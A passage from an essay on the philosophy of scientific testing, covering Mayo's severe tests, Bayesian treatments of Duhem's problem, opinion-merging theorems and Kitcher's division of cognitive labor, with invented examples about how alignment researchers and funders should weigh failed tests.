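Mayo's alternative, which she calls error statistics, assigns probabilities to the results of test procedures but not to hypotheses. A claim passes a severe test when the result fits the claim and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Mayo illustrates this with a study of whether some exposure causes lung cancer. The researchers will infer a risk only if the exposed group has so many extra cases that chance alone would produce such an excess 1 percent of the time. They find no difference. One of them still believes in the risk and looks for something that could have hidden it, such as a higher vitamin intake in the exposed group. He might also search the data for another illness that is more common in that group. He may find something that fits, but either search was likely to produce such a finding even if the exposure was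 harmless. If he looks at twenty unrelated illnesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18 percent.

Someone who blames an auxiliary has to meet the same standard, by showing that the suspected fault was present and that it could have produced an error of the observed size and pattern. Her confidence in the core doesn't help her show either. Mayo compares her to a doctor, who can test a patient for strep throat without listing every other possible cause of the symptoms or estimating how probable each is.

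If she has no such evidence, she may still be entitled to say that the failure does not refute the core. Mayo distinguishes this modest claim from the claim that the auxiliary was at fault. In the moon case, astronomers had only lukewarm evidence that the earth's rotation was steady enough, so they could not conclude that Newton was wrong. But Dorling's figure of 0.003 for the auxiliary implies that they had nearly established that the rotation was not steady. They turned out to be right about tidal friction, but in Mayo's view the discrepancy alone did not show it.

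Her main historical example is the 1919 solar eclipse, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight. Newton's theory predicted half the deflection that Einstein's did, and the accepted measurements favoured Einstein. Newton's defenders spent about three years proposing other causes. They suggested, for example, that air cooled by the moon's shadow had acted as a lens. Critics answered that this would have required a sharp temperature drop, which nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been far too small anyway.

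Another defender, the physicist Oliver Lodge, was a spiritualist who believed he could communicate with his dead son through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Mayo observes that Lodge's faith in Newtonian physics could easily have satisfied Dorling's conditions. Lodge would then have been entitled to be nearly certain that something other than gravity had bent the light. His contemporaries gave his conviction no weight and examined the causes he proposed.

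Einstein's supporters also had a result to explain away. One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's value. Arthur Eddington, who had led part of the expedition, blamed a mirror distorted by the sun's heat. He believed in Einstein's theory, which made the Newtonians more suspicious of his excuse. But the observers had recorded a serious change of focus when they developed the plates the night after the eclipse, and the standard method of estimating the deflection required them to know that change precisely. All but a few people on both sides accepted that the plates were unusable.

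In the lie-detection example, the researcher who blames the test cases would need comparable evidence. She could ask people who do not know the detector's results to judge which of the model's statements were lies of the relevant sort. She could also run the detector on a fresh set of undisputed lies. If it misses those too, bad test cases do not explain the failure. The demand for such evidence does not depend on Mayo's statistics, since *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) reaches a similar position from Karl Popper's philosophy, in which scientists can measure how well an auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to its own tests.

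### What follows from the failure alone

Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish two versions of Duhem's problem. In the logical version, a scientist knows only that the core and the auxiliary jointly implied a false prediction, and Dietrich and Honenberger agree with Duhem that this does not show which to blame. In the epistemic version, the scientist also knows something about how well supported each assumption is, and the problem can have a solution. They argue that most philosophers who claim to have solved the problem have used such information.

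They describe a case from genetics that Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology, had studied. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that when he crossed hybrid yellow mice, he got about 2.55 yellow offspring for every one of another colour, where Mendel's theory predicted three. He also could not breed a mouse that had inherited yellow from both parents. He suggested that germ cells carrying yellow tended to combine with cells that did not, which meant changing the theory's account of fertilisation. William Castle and Clarence Little proposed instead that embryos inheriting yellow from both parents died. On their account, the faulty assumption was an unstated one, that all the offspring were equally likely to survive. Their explanation also implied smaller litters, and Cuénot's crosses had produced fewer young. The litter sizes were independent evidence against the auxiliary assumption, of the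 kind Mayo requires.

Strevens (2001), himself a Bayesian, objects to Dorling in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*. He argues that the standard treatment begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. A failed test can affect the core in two ways. It shows that the core and the auxiliary are not both true, which was Duhem's concern. It may also favour the core over its rivals, or its rivals over the core, for reasons unrelated to the auxiliary. Dorling's likelihoods combine the two effects, so anyone who uses them has already assumed how the result bears on the core by itself.

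Strevens's solution isolates the first route by updating only on the fact that T and H are not both true. If T and H are independent, the result is:

posterior of T = P(T) × P(not-H) / (1 − P(T) × P(H))

For the moon, this gives the same 0.78 as Dorling's formula when every rival predicts the failure. If T and H start equally probable, they end equally probable, as Dietrich and Honenberger would expect. The more a researcher trusted her auxiliary, the more confidence she loses in the core. Her probability for the lie-detection core falls from 0.8 to 0.62 if she gave the test cases 0.6, and to 0.29 if she gave them 0.9.

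Strevens's formula leaves out what the rivals predicted, which is a reason to prefer Dorling's version in the moon case. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two solutions and favours Dorling's overall. Strevens's number is still a useful baseline, because anyone who claims that the core lost less than this must point to something in the result that counts against the rivals.

### Rivals nobody has formulated

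Information about rivals is hardest to get for the hypothesis that the core is false, which statisticians call the catch-all. The probability of the failure under the catch-all is an average over all the rivals, including those no one has formulated yet, weighted by how strongly each is believed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called this probability "utterly intractable" because estimating it would require predicting the future of science.

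In an invented example, a researcher gives the core a prior of 0.8. She thinks the failure had a probability of 0.4 if the core is true, and an average probability of 0.8 under the rivals she can name. Under rivals she can't name, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Unnamed rivals' share of belief in rivals | Probability of failure if the core is false | Posterior for the core |
|---|---|---|
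| 10 percent | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| 60 percent | 0.32 to 0.92 | 0.63 to 0.83 |

In a mature field where people have explored most of the alternatives, the first row may apply, and the failure clearly counts against the core. In a young field the second row is more realistic, and the researcher cannot tell whether the failure should raise or lower her confidence. Most alignment agendas are young, so someone who reports a precise posterior for one of them is relying on a guess about hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet.

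Salmon avoided this problem by comparing the core with one named rival at a time. The ratio of their posteriors depends only on their priors and on how probable each made the result, so the catch-all cancels. The researcher then learns whether the core has become more or less probable relative to that rival, but not how probable the core is. Mayo adds that if both hypotheses entail the result, the ratio does not change, even if the experiment tested one much more severely than the other.

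### Coherence and ranges of inputs

Dorling argued that subjective probability rationally constrains how scientists change their minds, and it does so even though they are free to choose their starting probabilities. A researcher who says that only bad test cases could make a sound approach fail cannot consistently say that she trusted the cases and also expected a sound approach to fail. Nor can she blame the test cases for this failure while giving full weight to an earlier success on the same cases. Norton regards this kind of consistency across a large body of evidence as the Bayesian approach's most important virtue. Requiring consistency limits which beliefs a person can hold together, but it still permits many sets of beliefs that contradict each other.

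Bayesians can also check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. In the moon case, if we vary only the auxiliary's prior over roughly the range Dorling thought credible, the core's posterior probability is between 0.75 and 0.90, so nobody with a prior in that range should abandon Newton's theory.

The lie-detection case gives a much wider spread. If the core's prior is 0.8, the prior for the test cases varies from 0.5 to 0.9, and the share of rivals predicting failure varies from 2 to 100 percent, the core's posterior ranges from 0.29 to 0.80. A researcher who reports only the 0.80 has picked the most convenient end of that range. Reporting the whole range would show an outsider that this trial settles little until people agree on what the rivals predicted.

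### Likelihoods written down before the test

Many of these choices are harmful because people make them after seeing the result. Suppose a researcher gives the core a prior of 0.8, and everyone agrees that the detector has a 0.9 chance of failing if the core is false. The only open question is how likely the detector is to fail if the core is true.

| What she says about the chance of failure if the core is true | Core after a failure | Core after a success |
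|---|---|---|
| 0.2, stated before the test | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 0.8, stated before the test | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 if it fails or 0.2 if it succeeds, stated afterwards | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The first two rows are coherent. A researcher who expects the detector to work gains a lot from a success and loses a lot from a failure, while one who expects it to fail gains or loses little either way. The third row combines the large gain with the small loss. To get both, a researcher would have to say after a failure that failure had been 80 percent likely under the core, and after a success that success had been 80 percent likely. These statements contradict each other, but an outsider hears only the one that matches the actual outcome, and so cannot detect the contradiction.

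Writing down the likelihood before the test forces her to choose one of the first two rows, but it doesn't guarantee that her number is good. She can protect the core by writing 0.8, but her colleagues will then know that she expected the detector to fail, and can hold her to the smaller gain if it works. She can still change her assessment if she discovers that half the examples were mislabelled, because that is new evidence. To keep this exception narrow, she could list in advance the faults she would accept as excuses and how she would check for each.

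### When a check on the auxiliary should change the verdict

Mayo's requirement is the better guide to whether a particular auxiliary was at fault. It is less useful for deciding how confident to be in the core, because it does not provide even the rough probability that a funder needs to choose between agendas. Bayesians also object that a claim can pass a severe test and remain improbable. Suppose one patient in a thousand has an illness, and a test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. A patient who tests positive then has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill. The core of an agenda is also hard to test severely, because a forecast about future systems could pass most trials on present models and still be false.

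A Bayesian can include Mayo's check on the auxiliary in the calculation. Suppose the lie-detection core starts at a probability of 0.8 and the test cases at 0.6, and the detector fails. Independent reviewers then examine the test cases, and their verdict is right 90 percent of the time whether the cases are good or bad.

| Share of rivals predicting the failure | Core before the review | Core if reviewers find a fault | Core if they find none |
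|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 2 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

If the rivals predicted the failure, the review matters more than the failed test did, and a Bayesian has the same reason as Mayo to insist on it. If almost none of them did, the review barely changes confidence in the core. The researcher would remain about 95 percent sure that the test cases were bad even after a fairly reliable review had found nothing wrong with them. Mayo would not allow her to blame the test cases for the failure, but a Bayesian would if the researcher had good grounds for the 2 percent, as Dorling thought astronomers did for the moon. She would struggle to find such grounds in a young field, where much of the probability given to rivals should go to hypotheses nobody has formulated.

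## Whether shared evidence must bring different priors together

Many Bayesians accept that researchers with different priors can disagree after the same failed test, but they think the disagreement is temporary. They expect people who keep sharing evidence to end up with much the same beliefs, whatever their priors were. If these Bayesians are right, it matters less that scientists' priors are partly personal.

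Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, defended the approach by treating objectivity as agreement that comes from shared statistical evidence, according to Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. He gave conditions under which a well-defined community of investigators can be almost certain in advance that they will reach such agreement. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart collect several similarly optimistic claims and argue that the mathematics supports only much weaker conclusions.

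### Different priors, same reading of each result

Suppose a believer gives an agenda's core a probability of 0.9 and a sceptic gives it 0.1. The agenda then fails four tests, and both think each failure was three times as likely if the core is false as if it is true. Each failure divides their odds by 3, so the four together divide them by 81. The believer's odds fall from 9 to 1/9 and the sceptic's from 1/9 to 1/729, which leaves their probabilities at 0.10 and 0.0014.

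The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.8 to about 0.1, but the believer's odds are still 81 times the sceptic's, because each result multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. Their probabilities come together only because the evidence pushes both towards zero, where even a large ratio between two probabilities is a small difference. If two of the tests had succeeded, and each success had counted 3 to 1 in favour, both people would have ended where they began, at 0.9 and 0.1.

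The remaining disagreement can still affect funding decisions. A funder who will support any agenda with at least a 1 in 20 chance of success would support this one based on the believer's final probability but reject it based on the sceptic's.

### The merging theorems

In this example, both people know exactly how much each result counts. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that does not require this knowledge. They considered two people who each assign a probability to every possible sequence of observations, however long. A person's opinions about theories, instruments and test conditions contribute to these probabilities.

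The theorem requires one person's beliefs to be absolutely continuous with respect to another's, which means that she gives zero probability to everything the other gives zero probability to. The two can disagree about any other probability as much as they like. For example, she can give an event a probability of 0.99 when the other gives it 0.01, but she can't give it 0.000001 when the other gives it 0.

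If one person's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to another's, and both see the same growing stream of observations, the first person should assign probability 1 to their predictions merging. Blackwell and Dubins measured the distance between two sets of predictions by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future sequence. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and the predictions merge if it approaches 0 as observations accumulate. If each person's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, both should expect their predictions to merge.

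The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of the probabilities that two people assigned in advance to the observations so far. Under absolute continuity, this ratio settles at a positive number as observations accumulate. If the two people went on making noticeably different predictions, new observations would keep turning out more probable under one person's predictions than the other's, and the ratio would keep changing. Their predictions must therefore converge.

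Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns predictions of observations. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a related result for statements in a formal language, which can include scientific theories. Two people who give zero probability to the same statements will come to agree about every statement in the language, provided that observations can eventually distinguish any two possibilities that the language describes differently.

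### How long agreement takes

John Earman, a philosopher of science, objected in his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?* that theorems like these do not guarantee any rate of convergence. Two people can satisfy the conditions and still disagree sharply after any given number of shared observations. Their predictions can also move apart for a while before they converge.

QuantEcon simulates a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. A sceptic initially expects heads on about 11 percent of flips, and an optimist on about 89 percent. After 600 flips, both expect heads on about 64 percent of future flips, but the distance between their predictions for the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. In this case the distance is roughly 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

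The coin example favors agreement because the flips are independent, the coin does not change, and both people know what heads means. An alignment agenda might have a few dozen serious tests before its deadline, on models that change every year. Even if its supporters and critics satisfied the conditions of the theorems, they could reasonably expect to agree eventually but have little reason to expect it before the deadline.

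### Certain by one's own lights

Mathematicians say that something happens "almost surely" if it has probability 1. In the merging theorems, that probability is calculated from the prior of one of the two people. The theorems imply that this person is certain their opinions will merge, but not that she is right.

In QuantEcon's coin example, both people spread their belief smoothly over all possible rates of heads, so both give zero probability to a long-run rate of exactly 65 percent. That is the coin's actual rate, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. The two people's predictions still come together, but QuantEcon uses a different theorem to explain why.

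A related result is about reaching the truth rather than agreement. If observations will eventually settle a claim, a Bayesian must be certain, with probability 1, that her credence in the claim will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour, who pointed out in 1980 that this does not show that a Bayesian will find the truth, only that "rational Bayesians are certain that he will".

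Belot (2013) gives an example in which this certainty looks immodest. A person sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it encodes a rational number, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. For any Bayesian, there are infinitely many sequences that would stop her from converging to the truth, yet she must give zero probability to meeting one of them. Belot objects to this certainty, not to the failures themselves, since no method succeeds on every sequence.

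A research community can therefore expect to reach agreement, and then reach it, but still be wrong. If all its members give zero probability to a possibility that is true, they may converge on something false. This is a practical concern because a whole community can exclude the same rival hypotheses when no one has formulated them.

### How much agreement the theorems assume

Earman also objected that the theorems assume much of the agreement they are supposed to establish. Two people who satisfy absolute continuity in both directions already assign probability zero to exactly the same events. He suggested that shared decisions about zero probabilities might help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this makes the assumption true by definition and leaves open whether real groups of researchers satisfy it.

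Miller and Sanchirico, in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, also doubt that rationality requires absolute continuity. People cannot always follow a rule against giving any possibility zero probability. If a quantity can take any value between 0 and 1, there are too many values for each to have a positive probability and for the total to be 1. Everyone has to give zero to most of the values, and two reasonable people may give positive probability to different ones. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on what people believe, and they want to base these on knowledge of human behaviour, ideally from experiments.

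Absolute continuity is also necessary for merging. If two people share evidence and one of them is certain that they will merge, her beliefs must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. Nielsen and Stewart go further and work out what she should expect when the condition only partly holds. They show that anyone's beliefs can be split into a share δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other person's beliefs and a share 1 − δ that lies entirely on things the other has ruled out. They then prove:

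probability of merging = δ

probability of polarizing in the limit = 1 − δ

Polarizing in the limit means the distance between the two people's predictions approaches 1, its largest possible value. Nielsen and Stewart call this result the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. It assumes that the shared observations eventually settle every question the two people have beliefs about. Under that assumption, she must give zero probability to the distance approaching 0.6, say, or swinging back and forth forever.

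In an invented case, an optimist thinks a lie detector's long-run accuracy could be any figure, and she spreads her belief smoothly over all of them. A doubter gives a probability of 0.7 to the same smooth spread and 0.3 to the detector merely guessing, with an accuracy of exactly 50 percent. The optimist gives that exact figure zero probability, so δ for the doubter is 0.7. Under the law, he should give 0.7 to merging with her and 0.3 to polarizing. She should be certain that they will merge, because he has not ruled out anything she expects.

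If the detector is guessing, the doubter becomes increasingly confident that its accuracy is exactly 50 percent. The optimist's estimate also approaches 50 percent, but she still gives zero probability to the exact figure. Their disagreement about that claim approaches the maximum possible, yet they make almost the same predictions about the next hundred trials. So polarization in the sense of the law can be harmless, and the law does not imply that researchers whose beliefs fail to merge end up in opposite camps.

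### Agreeing on every observation but not on the core

The more serious problem for alignment research is that people can come to agree about every future observation and still disagree about the core. If the core and a rival imply the same observations, no amount of data will change the ratio of their probabilities, so two people who began with different ratios will keep them. Gaifman and Snir exclude such cases by requiring that observations distinguish all the possibilities, and Nielsen and Stewart do so by requiring that the evidence eventually settle every question.

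Tests on present models can fail to bring alignment researchers with different priors together. Suppose two researchers have seen thousands of trials and agree that a tool detects 95 percent of lies in today's models. One thinks the tool has a 0.8 probability of working on much more capable models, and the other thinks the probability is 0.2. If both think the tool is equally likely to be accurate on present models whether or not it will work on later ones, another thousand trials on present models won't change either probability.

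They could still make progress by looking for evidence about whether the tool will transfer to more capable models, which more trials on one model would not provide. They might first agree on how its accuracy should change with capability if it will keep working and if it will not, then test it on a series of increasingly capable models. A steady decline in accuracy would change both their views.

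### Small doubts about what the signals mean

Even if the core is either true or false now and the tests bear on it directly, people have to know how reliable the tests are for the results to bring them to agreement. People in the usual models of learning know the tests' reliability, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, examine what happens when they are slightly unsure of it.

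Their main example has two possible states of the world and two kinds of signal. For an agenda, the states could be that its core is true or false, and the signals could be passed and failed tests. Suppose everyone knows that a test gives the right verdict 70 percent of the time. The pass rate will approach 70 percent if the core is true and 30 percent if it is false, so anyone who sees enough tests can tell whether the core is true.

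Now suppose Ann and Bob are slightly unsure how reliable the tests are, using invented figures for reliability. Ann gives the core a probability of 1/3, and Bob gives it 2/3. Ann is 99 percent sure that the tests are right between 69 and 71 percent of the time, and Bob is 99 percent sure that they are right between 74 and 76 percent of the time. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the tests have any reliability, including being wrong more often than right. Under that possibility, the pass rate is no evidence about the core.

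| Long-run pass rate | Ann's probability for the core | Bob's probability for the core |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.33 | above 0.99 |
| 70 percent | above 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 50 percent | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 30 percent | below 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 25 percent | 0.33 | below 0.01 |

Whatever the pass rate, Ann and Bob end up at least a third apart. Each is about 99 percent sure of learning the truth and about as sure that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues show that such disagreement persists as the doubt shrinks toward zero and the two people's expectations about the tests become almost identical. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because Ann and Bob still agree about how often future tests will pass and disagree only about what the passes mean.

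Losing trust in signals that look too surprising is generally reasonable, although Bob's behaviour looks strange because he treats a pass rate of 75 percent as near proof and one of 70 percent as no evidence at all. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, which would strongly suggest a secret weapons programme. If they found it everywhere, people would start to suspect the instruments.

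Whether small doubts prevent agreement depends on how people assign probability to rates far from the ones they expect. In one family of examples, Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement survives if this probability falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if it falls off slowly, as in a heavy-tailed distribution. Few people could say which kind describes their own beliefs. Current agreement isn't a reliable sign of lasting agreement either, because two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time and then separate as finer details of the data begin to matter.

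Alignment researchers disagree widely about whether results on present models transfer to later ones, so the doubts about how to interpret the data are not small. Anyone who expects the data to settle such a disagreement needs a reason to think people will interpret it in similar ways.

### When the same result moves people in opposite directions

Ann and Bob fail to come together, but a single piece of evidence can also drive two people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart show that a result makes the more confident person more confident and the less confident person less confident if and only if the first person's Bayes factor is above 1 and the second's is below 1. If two people disagree about a claim but agree on how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false, they always move in the same direction.

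In their example, two polling experts are forecasting an election between two parties, each with two candidates competing for its nomination. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 probability of winning and the other gives it 7/12. They then learn who won both nominations, and their probabilities move further apart without either expert making a mistake. The more doubtful expert considers the first party's nominee the weakest of the four candidates and lowers his probability to 1/3. The other considers the same nominee the strongest and raises hers to 2/3.

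In 2014, the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp applied this reasoning to earlier experiments in which people's beliefs had moved apart. Nielsen and Stewart report that the psychologists justified some of that behaviour in Bayesian terms. The people in those experiments may still have been reasoning badly, because bias can also move beliefs apart.

A disagreement about an auxiliary question can produce this effect even if people start with the same view of the core. In another invented case, two researchers each give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that an interpretability method works. The method produces a tidy account of how a model does arithmetic. They agree on how probable this was in each situation:

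| Situation | Chance of a tidy account |
|---|---|
| The method works and real mechanisms are tidy | 0.9 |
| The method works and real mechanisms are messy | 0.1 |
| The method does not work | 0.4 |

One researcher is 90 percent sure that the mechanisms inside networks are tidy, and the other is 90 percent sure that they are messy. If the method works, the first expects a tidy account with a probability of 0.82, and the second with a probability of 0.18. If it does not work, both expect one with a probability of 0.4. Both start out 50 percent sure that the method works. After seeing a tidy account, the first becomes 67 percent sure and the second 31 percent sure.

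If they ran the method on many models and trusted the table, they would eventually agree, because the share of tidy accounts would approach 90, 10 or 40 percent, and each figure fits only one of the situations. They could probably agree sooner by studying a few networks whose mechanisms they already know, because that would address the question they disagree about.

### Looking harder at unwelcome results

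So far, the likelihoods have been fixed before the evidence arrives. In practice, people often revise them after looking more closely at a result, and they tend to look more closely at results they dislike. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly considers two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. When they read a mixed set of studies, each accepts the ones that support their view fairly quickly, searches the others for flaws and alternative explanations, and ends up more confident than before.

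Kelly argues that this can be reasonable. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends partly on what else could explain it. Someone who has looked for other explanations and found a good one knows something that a less careful reader does not, even if she looked only because the result annoyed her. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes how Kelly contrasts this behaviour with a kind of dogmatism that the philosopher Saul Kripke discussed. Such a dogmatist assumes that any evidence against her view is misleading and dismisses it without examining it.

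Selective scrutiny is better than dogmatism, but it can mislead a person even if every flaw she finds is real. Suppose ten studies support a claim and ten oppose it. Half of each group have a hidden flaw that makes them worthless, and each sound study favours its side by 3 to 1. A supporter checks only the ten unfavourable studies and correctly discards five. If she counts all ten favourable studies at full weight, they outweigh the remaining five by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. An opponent who does the reverse reaches 243 to 1 against the claim. If both start with a probability of 0.5, they move to 0.996 and 0.004, although the sound studies are evenly balanced.

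The supporter's mistake is to give full weight to studies she has not checked. If she knows that half of them are probably flawed, and that a flawed study is equally likely to come out either way, each unchecked study should count only 5 to 3. Together, the ten favourable studies then count about 165 to 1 in favour, while the five sound unfavourable ones count 243 to 1 against. She ends at about 0.40, slightly below where she started. She can therefore check unwelcome results more carefully without biasing her conclusion, as long as she gives less weight to the results she has not checked.

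An agenda's supporters will often find more faults in failed tests than its critics do, and some of those faults will be real. An outsider would need to know how carefully the supporters also checked the successful tests to judge how much these faults should change anyone's mind. If critics have checked the successes as carefully as supporters checked the failures, the two groups can remove most of the imbalance by exchanging findings.

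### Four failures, two readings

The believer, who started at 0.9, and the sceptic, who started at 0.1, came close together after four failures because both treated each failure as 3 to 1 evidence against the core. Suppose instead that the believer treats each failure as only 1.03 to 1 evidence against it, as Dorling's astronomer did with the evidence about the moon, while the sceptic still treats it as 3 to 1.

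| Failures so far | Believer at 3 to 1 | Believer at 1.03 to 1 | Sceptic at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.0014 |

The believer ends at 0.89 and the sceptic at 0.0014. Both have seen the same four failures and lowered their probabilities, yet they are further apart than at the start. If the failures continued and neither changed how she read them, the believer would eventually come to agree with the sceptic, but her probability would not fall below one half until the 75th failure. If she read each failure at 3 to 1, it would fall below one half at the third.

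The difference between their readings could come almost entirely from a disagreement about what rival hypotheses predicted. The believer's 1.03 comes from the numbers in the moon case, 0.6 for the auxiliary and 2 percent for the share of rivals that predicted the failure. The same formula gives the sceptic 3 if she puts the auxiliary at 0.67 and thinks every rival predicted the failure. They nearly agree about the quality of the test, so arguing at length about whether the researchers ran it properly would not help them much. They need to discuss what someone who doubted the core should have expected.

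Differences in likelihoods can also outweigh large differences in priors. If one researcher starts at 0.99 and treats each failure as 3 to 1 evidence against an agenda, while another starts at 0.5 and treats each as 1.03 to 1, then after six failures the first is at 0.12 and the second at 0.46. Writing down likelihoods before the next test therefore helps most to resolve a disagreement when both sides agree on the numbers. If they don't agree, more shared data may leave them as far apart as before, or further.

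## The argument that a field needs researchers who do not give up

The merging theorems give conditions under which researchers will eventually agree, but a community can agree too early. If everyone abandons an approach after a few bad results, nobody produces the evidence that might have changed their minds. Several philosophers have argued that a field therefore needs some people who keep working on an approach after most of their colleagues have left it.

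### Spreading the risk

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made this argument in a 1977 essay. He held that scientists share values such as accuracy, scope and simplicity but weigh them differently, so they reach different decisions from the same evidence. Kuhn thought these differences helped science by spreading the risk. If all scientists followed one rule, they would change theories at the same time. They might drop an old theory before anyone had exhausted it, or ignore a new one while it was still too rough to look better.

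*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the problem with an imaginary example. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old theory of combustion over Antoine Lavoisier's new one by 0.51 to 0.49, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but nobody planning research for the community would assign every chemist to one theory because of a difference of 0.02.

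Kitcher also gives a real example, the theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that only impossibly large forces could move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway, and geologists accepted a version of it in the 1960s. Kitcher allows that du Toit's choice may have been irrational but thinks geology was better off for it. Such stories are easy to collect because people remember the holdouts who turned out to be right. But Kitcher's argument does not depend on them, since he also thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley kept defending the old chemistry, which was wrong.

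Lakatos defended researchers who do not give up, on the condition that they keep their programme's record public. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that this permission has no practical force without a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long recovery, and if it is reasonable to wait ten years, it is hard to say why waiting eleven would be unreasonable. Feyerabend was happy with this conclusion because he distrusted fixed rules of method, but it is less welcome to a funder who has to decide which grants to renew.

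### How many people should work on the less likely approach

Kitcher turns the question from whether one person may hold out to how many people a community should want on each approach. He assumes that extra researchers raise an approach's chance of success by less and less. One of his formulas for the chance that an approach succeeds with n people working on it is:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

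Here p is the chance that the approach would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly its chance of success rises as more people work on it. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two approaches can work.

In an invented example, a field has twenty researchers. The value of p is 0.5 for the first approach and 0.3 for the second, and k is 0.2 for both. The percentages in the table are rounded.

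| Researchers on first and second approach | First succeeds | Second succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 49.1% | 0% | 49.1% |
| 19 and 1 | 48.9% | 5.4% | 54.3% |
| 14 and 6 | 47.0% | 21.0% | 67.9% |
| 11 and 9 | 44.5% | 25.0% | 69.5% |

The twentieth person on the first approach adds 0.2 percentage points to its chance of success, while the first person on the second approach adds 5.4. The best division therefore puts eleven people on the first approach and nine on the second, even though everyone agrees that the first is more promising. Alignment agendas are not usually mutually exclusive in the way Kitcher assumes. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds under this division drops to about 58 percent, which is still higher than 49 percent.

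If every researcher wants to work on the approach more likely to succeed, all of them will choose the first. Kitcher shows that selfish researchers can divide the work in a way that gives the community a better chance. Suppose they care only about winning a prize, and everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. If all twenty work on the first approach, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize. Someone who moves alone to the second has a 5.4 percent chance, so people start to move. They stop when fourteen are on the first approach and six are on the second, because nobody can then gain by moving, even if the six still think the first is more likely to succeed. With this split, the community's chance of success is close to the best available.

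This mechanism can fail if an approach needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher's other formula gives an S-shaped curve, so the first few researchers achieve little. If each approach in the example needs eight people to reach its full promise, a researcher who switches alone has only a 1.3 percent chance of the prize and will not switch. Three who switch together each have about a 3.2 percent chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who take their students with them can be useful to a field, because they can start work on a neglected approach that no one would join alone.

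### Rewards for being first

Michael Strevens develops the point about incentives in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains this custom as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Making the same discovery again adds little, so the reward goes to the first. This leads scientists to consider how promising a programme is and how many people are already competing for the credit. Scientists with the same beliefs can therefore still choose different programmes.

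Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the argument assumes the winner has contributed something that will last. Journals award priority when they publish a finding, usually before anyone has repeated the experiment. Romero cites the biotechnology company Amgen, which tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in early-stage cancer research and succeeded with only 11 percent. Other scientists had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that held up. The models may also be fragile. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two of Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions changes the models' behaviour qualitatively.

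Romero's objection seems to apply to alignment as well. A researcher can earn credit for a well-received paper in a popular agenda whether or not that agenda ever makes an advanced system safe. If researchers are rewarded for papers rather than for eventual success, crowding reduces each person's reward less, and fewer people have a reason to move to a neglected agenda. Funders can partly offset this by paying for work on the neglected agenda directly. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, similarly argues that a good distribution of research effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

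### Zollman's bandit model

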